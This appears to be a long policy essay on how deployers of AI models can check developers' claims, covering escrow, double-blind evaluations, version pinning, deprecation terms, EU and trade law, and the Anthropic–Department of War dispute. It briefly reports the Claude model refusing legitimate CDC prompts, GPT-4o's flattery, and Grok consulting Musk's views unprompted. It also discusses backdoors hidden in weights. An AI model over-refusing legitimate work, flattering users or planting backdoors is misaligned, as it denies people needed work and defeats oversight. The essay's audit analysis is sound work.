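| Full publication | Everyone sees whatever the developer publishes | The developer, which cannot take it back | Copying, misuse and gaming |
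| Chosen inspector | The inspector sees the material or test results, and deployers see a report | The inspector, by contract, and the developer as far as it has agreed to act on the findings | Legal work, code review and reliance on the inspector |
| Regulator | Officials see the material, and deployers may see nothing | The developer, by law | Public money, possible leaks and political interference |
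| Escrow | The holder keeps the material, and deployers see it only after a release event | The developer and the holder, by contract | Secure storage and disputes over release events |

### Publication as protection against lock-in

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get the copies back. This is a serious drawback if the model turns out to be dangerous, but it also protects a deployer that is about to build a product around the model.

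*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini, 1988) explains why a monopolist might invite competitors to make its product. Suppose a deployer would have to spend 12 to build its product around a model. The model is worth 10 a year to the deployer for two years, and costs 2 a year to run. Once the deployer has spent the 12, the developer can charge it 10 each year. The deployer would lose the 12, so it doesn't build the product.

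Now suppose other companies can run the model in the second year. Competition drives the price down to 2, and the deployer gains 8 that year. It will then pay up to 6 in the first year, because its gains of 4 that year and 8 the next would cover the 12 it spent. The developer earns 6 − 2 = 4 instead of nothing. In a well-known example from the semiconductor industry, IBM wanted a second supplier for the processor in its personal computer, and Intel licensed its design to AMD.

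A developer that publishes its weights on the first day has already kept its promise, but if it promises to publish them after a year, the deployer has to trust it until then. Either way, the protection covers only the published version, and the developer can keep its next model closed.

Published weights protect a deployer because the deployer can run them itself or hire someone else to. If the developer continues to run the system, publication only gives outsiders something to compare the running system with.

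### X's "For You" code

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is the best-known example of a company publishing the source code of a system it still runs. That system is the "For You" feed, which selects the posts each user sees. X belongs to SpaceX, whose AI division also publishes the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok.

Twitter first published part of the feed's code in 2023. Messing saw no sign that the code was inauthentic but described it as highly redacted and incomplete. It did include the weight given to each kind of reaction. For example, a reply that drew a response from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University pointed out that platforms change these weights often, so the published weights would be useful only if Twitter kept them up to date.

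In January 2026 X published a new version, and Musk promised monthly releases with notes explaining the changes, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The notes that X (2026) published in May describe how the new system works. A model based on Grok predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, block its author and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a number that X has chosen and adds up the results:

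score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

X left the weights for actions such as likes and replies out of the January release. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 5%. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks higher. If the weight for replies is 10 instead, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.54, so B ranks higher. A reader who has all the code but not the weights cannot tell which post the user will see first.

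Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the numbers "for security reasons". X also left out the model and any information about its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said outsiders could not use the release for an audit, although it gave the impression that they could. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) quotes a related argument that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

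The May release added a small two-layer model that outsiders could run, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces part of a TechCrunch report, says that on 13 August X published the weights for the different signals, the model's configuration and the code for its filters, making the published code 10 to 15 times larger. Outsiders can run some parts, including the ranker. The report does not mention the training data.

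X also introduced a tool that shows frequent posters whether it has attached labels to their account or posts that may limit their reach. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X as saying that it wants people to be able to work out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach". The tool is useful because it gives users information about their own accounts, which the general code would not reveal. But X supplies the labels, so a user who suspects it of hiding a restriction has to trust X that the list is complete.

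Outsiders can therefore confirm what the published code does with the inputs they give it, but the code alone does not show that X's servers run it with the same settings, or that X makes no adjustments afterwards. Musk seems to have recognised this. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he promised in July to publish X's entire codebase after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. The outside check is the most valuable part of the promise, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

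### A test that neither side can read

An outside tester of a closed model usually sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could see them and, deliberately or by accident, train its next model on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the alternative was for the developer to hand over its weights. In August 2026 Google and four partners announced a test that did not require the tester to expose its questions or the developer to hand over its weights.

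One partner was AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported its launch that January by Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. One party starts the agreed software in a trusted execution environment on a rented server. It can switch the environment off but has no other special powers.
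2. Both parties check the hardware's signed statement about which software is running.
3. The developer sends in its weights and the code that runs them. The tester sends in its questions and its scoring code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, which may have parts blacked out. A tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both parties approve, the environment runs the test and releases the results to whichever of them they have agreed should get them.

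AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI could read the questions and answers but not the weights, and Google could not read the questions or the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

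Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Google could not easily remove proprietary functions from the code that runs Gemini, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds, because each build takes a secret signing key as an input. And Google's own services signed and verified the statement about which software was running.

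Google therefore supplied the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the environment. The pilot protects well against questions leaking into Google's training data by accident. It protects less well against a determined attempt by Google to read them, which would be the main worry for a tester that distrusted the developer.

AVERI had only black-box access, and its results apply to the weights that Google loaded that day. To rely on those results, a deployer would need evidence that its service uses the same weights, and would need to know how many models the developer had tested. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading laboratory tried 27 private variants on a public ranking and published the top scorer. A developer could do the same with confidential tests if it were free to suppress results it disliked.

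Trask and colleagues say that the technology adds less than 5% to the computing a test needs, and that the main obstacle is now the human work of arranging legal agreements and reviewing code. Standard contracts and reusable code could reduce that work for later tests.

### Review by the US government

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reports that OpenAI agreed that week to comply with the voluntary order. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had described the arrangements as a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework for the reviews, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

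Government reviewers can bring expertise and secret information that a private inspector lacks, such as knowledge of how foreign hackers work. But a deployer that cannot read the criteria learns very little when a model passes. The reviewers might have tested whether it helps with biological weapons without checking whether the developer stores customers' prompts. A deployer outside the United States has another reason for caution, because the government's order that June to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models targeted foreign nationals.

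### Source code in EU and trade law

The European Union has published its conditions. Article 74(13) of the AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities access to the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- Access to the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
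- The authority has exhausted testing, auditing and other checks based on the data and documentation it received, or these have proved insufficient.

The authority must keep what it learns confidential, so a deployer would benefit from its decision without seeing the code.

The requirements themselves do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

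Article 74(13) mentions source code but not weights. The Act's rules on certification before sale expressly let an approved inspection body examine trained models and their parameters as a last resort. The difference matters because source code reveals little about how a model will behave. The company that sells a high-risk system may also have built it around somebody else's model, and may have neither that model's code nor its weights. Article 92 partly fills this gap by letting the European Commission request access to general-purpose models, including their source code.

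Some trade agreements limit when governments may demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each country from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member as a condition of selling or using the software. Regulators and courts may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case, as long as they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The Trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software used in critical infrastructure.

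Supporters of these clauses fear that a government could demand source code as a condition of entering its market and pass the code to local competitors. Even honest governments could leak it. If 20 governments held copies and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the code in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 33%.

Critics reply that the clauses make routine inspection before sale harder. An exception for specific investigations helps only after a regulator suspects a problem, and New York City's DNA program gave its users no sign that it was dropping data. The legal scholar Kristina Irion warned in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that accountability would suffer as a result. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source code rules in World Trade Organization talks, saying that countries needed room to debate their own policies.

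The critics' concern about hidden behaviour and the supporters' concern that every extra copy adds risk are both valid. Inspection on the developer's premises, or in a sealed environment like the one in the AVERI pilot, would address much of both, since the regulator would not need a copy. These clauses restrict governments, not private buyers. The CPTPP expressly allows companies to agree to provide source code in a commercial contract, so a deployer with enough bargaining power can still insist on it.

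### Escrow

In ordinary software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent. The agent releases the code to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The customer needs more than the code, so a careful contract also covers the build instructions and lets the agent check that the deposit compiles into a working program. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the serving code, any filters and the settings.

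Escrow could solve the problem of delayed publication in Farrell and Gallini's argument. The developer would deposit its weights before the deployer spent the 12, with an irrevocable instruction to publish them after a year. The developer then couldn't stop publication if it was later tempted to keep its monopoly.

It is harder to agree on which events should trigger an early release. The maker of a coding tool like Windsurf would most want the weights if its supplier cut it off because a rival was about to buy it. But the developer would object most strongly to a release in that case, since the weights would go to the rival. The two sides might compromise by having a neutral hosting company run the model for the deployer for a year, without giving the deployer a copy. Escrow is also subject to the law, so a US escrow holder would probably have been unable to help foreign customers during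 the government's suspension order in June 2026.

The holder also becomes a target for thieves. A developer can reduce this risk by depositing encrypted weights with one organisation and splitting the key among three others, any two of which can reconstruct it. A single thief or dishonest employee could then do little, but two key holders would have to cooperate when a release was due.

### Tang's three steps

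Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has proposed a form of escrow that serves the public as well as individual customers. SpaceX's AI division had invited Tang to help with the release of X's feed code. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) writes that releasing the running weights alone could have led to fraud and would not have established which system X had released. The same problem affects the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards. Outsiders can't confirm that the tested model is the one on sale or that the published test record is complete.

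Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys. It also makes the model's calculations repeatable, so that someone with the same version can rerun a request and get the same answer.
2. It runs the tests for its safety report in a trusted execution environment, which makes a permanent record of the full transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and the hardware's signed statement.
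3. It places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it. Anyone can then check the hash and repeat the tests.

Tang suggests, for example, releasing the escrowed model once public models exceed it on every risk the developer tracks. Publishing it would then give attackers little they did not already have. Until the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model had produced particular answers.

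The proposal makes lying about a test much riskier, because the developer knows that others will eventually be able to repeat the test. In the inequality *pL* > *g*, the escrow raises *p*, the chance of discovery, but a long delay may reduce *L*, the developer's loss if discovered. If the release comes three years later, the customers the developer misled may have left and the managers responsible may have moved on. A contract could help by making the developer set aside money until the release and forfeit it if the reported results turn out to be false.

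Tang's example of a release condition also leaves room for argument, because someone has to decide which risks count and whether public models have caught up. A developer with something to hide would argue that they had not. A fixed date would be harder to dispute, but the holder would then have to publish the model even if it was still unusually dangerous. Even a genuine recording could make the result look more impressive than it was, because a developer could rehearse the tests elsewhere, adjust the model until it passed, and record only the final run.

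### What a deployer could do with released weights

A deployer that receives weights from an escrow holder still has to run them. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. Holding it in memory would require 25 of the 80-gigabyte processors used in the AVERI pilot, and handling users' requests would require more memory. Most deployers would therefore hire a hosting company. They would also need a licence that took effect when the weights were released, because having a copy of a model does not give them the right to use it commercially.

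A deployer with the weights could audit the model's internals, rerun old requests to check whether the developer had served that version, or train the model further for its own purposes. It would not receive the developer's later improvements, and it could not rebuild the model from scratch without the training data.

How much this is worth depends on the product. A coding tool that had to fall back on a two-year-old model would probably lose customers to competitors with newer ones. A hospital that uses a model to sort incoming letters could keep the old one running for years, and might prefer a version it has already tested and that nobody else can change.

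## Updates, settings and later versions

An inspection report describes one version of a system. If an auditor examines a model in June and the developer replaces it in July, the report is still accurate, but it describes a model that is no longer in use. How much of the report remains useful depends on what the developer changed.

### Three kinds of change

A developer can replace a model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a well-known test in which GPT-4's score at telling whether a number was prime dropped from 84% to 51% within three months. They write that customers could not return to the earlier version. That was true of people using the ChatGPT app, but programmers could still choose between dated March and June versions, which is how the researchers who ran the test compared them.

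A developer can also change the system prompt, a filter or a setting without changing the weights. This takes minutes, requires no training, and can change the answers to a whole class of questions.

Finally, a developer can release a successor under a new name. A deployer doesn't have to adopt it at first, but its competitors probably will, and the developer will eventually retire the old model. The deployer therefore depends on the terms of a model that didn't exist when it signed the contract.

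Changes to a prompt or program are much easier to re-inspect than changes to a model's weights. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that engineers can compare two versions of a prompt or program line by line, but cannot usefully do this with weights. Two models might differ in all 70 billion weights and behave almost identically, or differ in a few and behave differently only when a trigger appears. An inspector can check a prompt change by reading the new lines and repeating the behavioural tests, but has to redo most of the audit after a change of weights.

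### Grok's published prompts

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

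Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode that February. After the latest incident, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, to tighten its reviews, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

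Once xAI published Grok's prompt on GitHub, readers could see its wording and edit history. But they couldn't confirm that the live bot was using the published text. An employee who evades review to edit the live prompt has no reason to edit the public copy. Publication would reliably expose such a change only if Grok's servers loaded their prompt directly from the public file, or if hardware attestation confirmed which prompt they had loaded.

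The published text has only partly explained Grok's later behaviour. In July 2025 xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had reversed its prompt changes. Anyone reading the repository could have identified the new line as a possible cause. However, xAI later said the main cause was a code update, live for 16 hours, that had reactivated old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. A reader who checked only the current prompt file would have missed that cause.

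That same week, the programmer Simon Willison asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that, because xAI had built it, it should look up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this. The behaviour came from the weights combined with a search tool, so a reader could not have foreseen it even from a complete and genuine copy of the prompt.

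### Fixing the version

The simplest protection for a deployer is to request a model by a fixed name. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to one dated version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but gpt-5-mini is an alias, a general name that OpenAI can point to different versions over time. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer had learned that the dated version of GPT-5 mini would shut down. The customer asked whether the alias would still work, which model it would point to, and whether it was safe to switch to it. Switching might keep the customer's product running, but possibly on a model the customer had never tested.

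A dated name is still only a label that the provider applies. Tang proposes including a hash in the name so that anyone who later obtained the model could check the label. The name may also cover only the weights, leaving the provider free to change the filters around them.

In ordinary software, programmers fix the exact version of every component by listing it in a lockfile. Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent for AI systems, whose components often depend on each other in undocumented ways. For example, a search index works only with the model that turned its documents into numbers, and a prompt may rely on answers arriving in a particular format. If one component changes, the system may keep running but give worse answers.

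A lockfile records which versions the deployer wants, but it can't make a supplier keep providing them. Cesarano and Monperrus say continued availability requires either a local copy of each part or a neutral registry that cannot rewrite its history. A deployer of a closed model usually has neither, so Cesarano and Monperrus call for negotiated contracts on versions, backed by a cryptographic record of what the provider is serving.

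A public append-only log, like those Apple and Microsoft use for their protected AI services, could provide this record. The developer would add an entry for every release, with hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and settings, and label each answer with the entry for the release that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its search index, a filter and its system prompt all change, while the usual measures of speed and errors look normal. With these labels, the deployer could compare answers from before and after each change and find the likely cause.

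GitHub is a weaker record than an append-only log because a repository's owner can rewrite its history, although anyone who kept an earlier copy could expose the change. Neither record can stop a developer from mislabeling an answer. The deployer would need attestation, cryptographic proofs or statistical tests of the answers to catch that.

### Notice and retirement dates

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. This is disruptive, but safer than silently substituting another model, because the deployer finds out immediately. Retirement dates may differ for customers who use Claude through a cloud platform.

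Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, an undated page that appears to be an earlier version of this policy, promised at least six months' notice and said each model would remain available until a specific date at least a year after launch. If the page is older, Anthropic has cut its minimum notice by about two-thirds. A provider can rewrite a policy on its website as easily as a system prompt, so a deployer that needs six months' notice should have it written into its contract.

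Microsoft promises Azure OpenAI customers that it will not retire a generally available model within 365 days of launch and will give at least 60 days' notice before retiring it. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI gives at least three months' notice for specialised model variants but as little as two weeks for previews, and may give less for safety or compliance reasons.

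Even a long notice period can leave a deployer unsure what to test. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on 2 June 2026 the company gave six months' notice that it would remove several image models. OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement, but for one of those models it now recommends two versions of gpt-image-2.6 instead. A deployer that had started testing in June would have had to decide whether to test again.

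### US government contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US federal government, has written some of the most detailed public terms on changes to AI models. Its clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is agency policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a contractor can't avoid it by citing its own policy on retiring models.

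Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, sets out what the clause requires when a model changes:

- Before retiring or replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model still works. This must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- If the contractor identifies a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes it less truthful, it must report the change within seven days. The report must cover the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm it found.
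- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this.

According to Will, the government can also suspend use of a model at any time. This gives the tests some force, since a contractor that fails one may lose business immediately.

The period of access to the successor is the most useful of these terms for a deployer, because notice alone doesn't show whether a replacement works. But "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee. The seven days also begin only when the contractor identifies the change, and the clause can't ensure that this happens quickly. Even if the contractor identified the change immediately, an agency that sends 10,000 requests a day could receive 70,000 answers from the altered model before being notified.

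Many contractors resell somebody else's model and don't control when it retires. The clause requires these contractors to pass on the supplier's notice within five business days and to make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava notes that Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, giving 61 days' notice. If a contractor took a week to pass that on, an agency would have 54 days left. A 30-day trial would leave it 24 days to switch to the successor, or to find another supplier if the trial went badly.

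Earlier drafts are also useful models for private buyers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe a June version that required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change. Emergency changes required immediate notice, followed by a description of any way to reverse them. The draft also said that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Even a customer as powerful as the US government was therefore prepared to rely on notice and its own tests, without seeing the code or weights.

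### Freezing or updating

A deployer that freezes a system can inspect it once and rely on the result until something changes. But a frozen model ("trapped in amber", in the words of an appeals court in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War) also keeps its flaws. Attackers continue to look for weaknesses in the serving software, and the model falls further behind its competitors. The developer also has reason to worry about old copies, which lack any safeguards it has added since.

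Users may want to keep a model for the qualities that its critics consider dangerous. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although many users had campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat had earlier reported one critic's argument that the model's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that users' devotion to it was evidence of the problem. If that critic was right, a promise never to change GPT-4o would have preserved a harmful product.

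An updatable system has the opposite weakness, because a developer that can install a security fix can install a backdoor the same way. In the trust game, the developer's program persuaded the deployer only because the developer couldn't change it afterwards. If the developer can change it without the deployer's consent, the deployer again has only the developer's promise to rely on.

A deployer can compromise by freezing each version for a limited time. Suppose a full inspection costs *C*, and that being *t* months out of date costs the deployer *bt* a month in lost business and unfixed flaws. If it inspects and adopts a new version every *T* months, its average monthly cost is

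*C*/*T* + *bT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/*b*). With an inspection cost of $90,000 and *b* = $5,000, the deployer should update every six months, at an average cost of $30,000 a month. If better tools cut the cost of inspection to a quarter, it should update every three months, and the average cost would fall by half. Cheaper inspection therefore makes updates safer and more frequent. A provider that retires its models after a year sets an upper limit on *T*, whatever the formula gives.

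The formula assumes that the harm from delaying updates grows gradually, but a serious security flaw can't wait three months. A contract could therefore let the developer fix the serving software immediately and have the deployer review the fix afterwards, while new weights and prompts would still need the deployer's approval first. Attackers could use a fix published two weeks in advance to find the flaw, so the developer could instead show urgent fixes to an inspector in confidence. The contract should also penalize the developer if the later review finds no emergency, to discourage it from labeling ordinary changes as urgent.

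### Meta's open releases

A deployer with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using that version without anyone's permission, and can update it by training it further. Unless the deployer can afford to build a successor, it still depends on the developer for one. Meta is a good test of whether deployers can predict what a company will do next from its past openness.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 with downloadable weights. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* reports the Meta chief executive's view that the company's models had to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard. Zuckerberg didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed platform, as it had on Apple's, and argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because it didn't make its money from selling access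 to them.

These were plausible reasons to expect more open releases, but they reflected Meta's interests at the time, which could change. Meta had also kept some control over the models it released. In 2023, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected that Llama 2 didn't qualify because Meta's licence restricted how people could use it.

A year after the Llama 3.1 release, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Even if the risks justify caution, a deployer that had built its product around Llama expecting open successors had no contract to enforce, and Meta had pledged no money that it would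 forfeit if it stopped releasing models openly.

Meta cannot recall the copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded, but that release does not limit what Meta does with later models. A deployer that wants assured access to a later model would need a separate commitment made before that model exists, such as a contract requiring the developer to place the weights of each new version in escrow on the day it goes on sale.

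## The dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic over Claude

In 2026 two US courts had to consider what Anthropic might do to Claude after selling it to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and what it might put into the next model. The Department said it could not trust Anthropic to leave Claude working as the military needed. Anthropic did not want the Department to use Claude for two purposes that Anthropic considered unsafe.

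### Two restrictions that Anthropic kept

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Lin of the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, sets out a largely undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

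Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed many uses that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives an example of autonomous warfare in which a system identifies a target, decides that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launches the strike by itself.

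In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department.

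Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's order had no statutory basis. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the two court cases concern these designations.

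### The Department's fears and Anthropic's evidence

The Department's reasons come almost entirely from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also warned that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

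Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They described the following arrangement:

- Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or one of its main contractors, and has no other role in deploying it.
- The deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Department's prompts.
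- An update is a newly trained model that completely replaces the old one, and the Department has to approve it first.
- Before approval, the Department and the cloud providers test each version on prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael told the Northern District of California that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They were now worried about "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a later version.

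Michael had also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two restrictions if the Department called the company for permission in real time. A military has good reason to dislike this arrangement, because a commander could be waiting for a company's answer during an attack. But Anthropic had proposed it as a contractual procedure, not a technical means of controlling Claude.

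The last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

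### What Anthropic could not see

Anthropic knew even less about the Department's conduct than the Department knew about Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The federal court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically.

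If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak, a contractor or the press. So *p*, the chance of discovery in the inequality *pL* > *g*, was low. The Department's loss from discovery, *L*, may not have been large either. Anthropic could have sued or refused to supply the next version, but it could not have switched off the version in use. Anthropic's lack of access to the deployed model meant that the Department did not need to fear a remote shutdown, but it also left Anthropic with little power to enforce its terms.

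Even if a restriction exists only in a contract, officials may obey it because it is an obligation, and a government lawyer who foresees a prohibited use can object. But Anthropic had to rely on the Department's own staff to comply or object, much as a deployer with only black-box access has to rely on the developer's staff.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results, partly because Congress had defined "supply chain risk" more broadly in one statute than in the other.

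| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
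| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only reason specific to Anthropic was "trust". Lin read the narrower statute as dealing with "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the government had no specific reason to suspect that it would commit sabotage.

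Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Some evidence was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the Department formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The statute required the Department to consider less drastic measures, but nothing in the record described any that it had considered. Lin's ruling left the Department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

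The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the broader statute. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic acknowledged that "the company encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it from performing certain tasks. These restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

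The evidence in California includes one example of such refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. The refusals are evidence that Anthropic's training can get in the way of legitimate government work, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic provides specifically for national security users.

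Bot Mutiny quotes the majority opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote kill switch, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department would need those versions because it could not keep using systems "trapped in amber".

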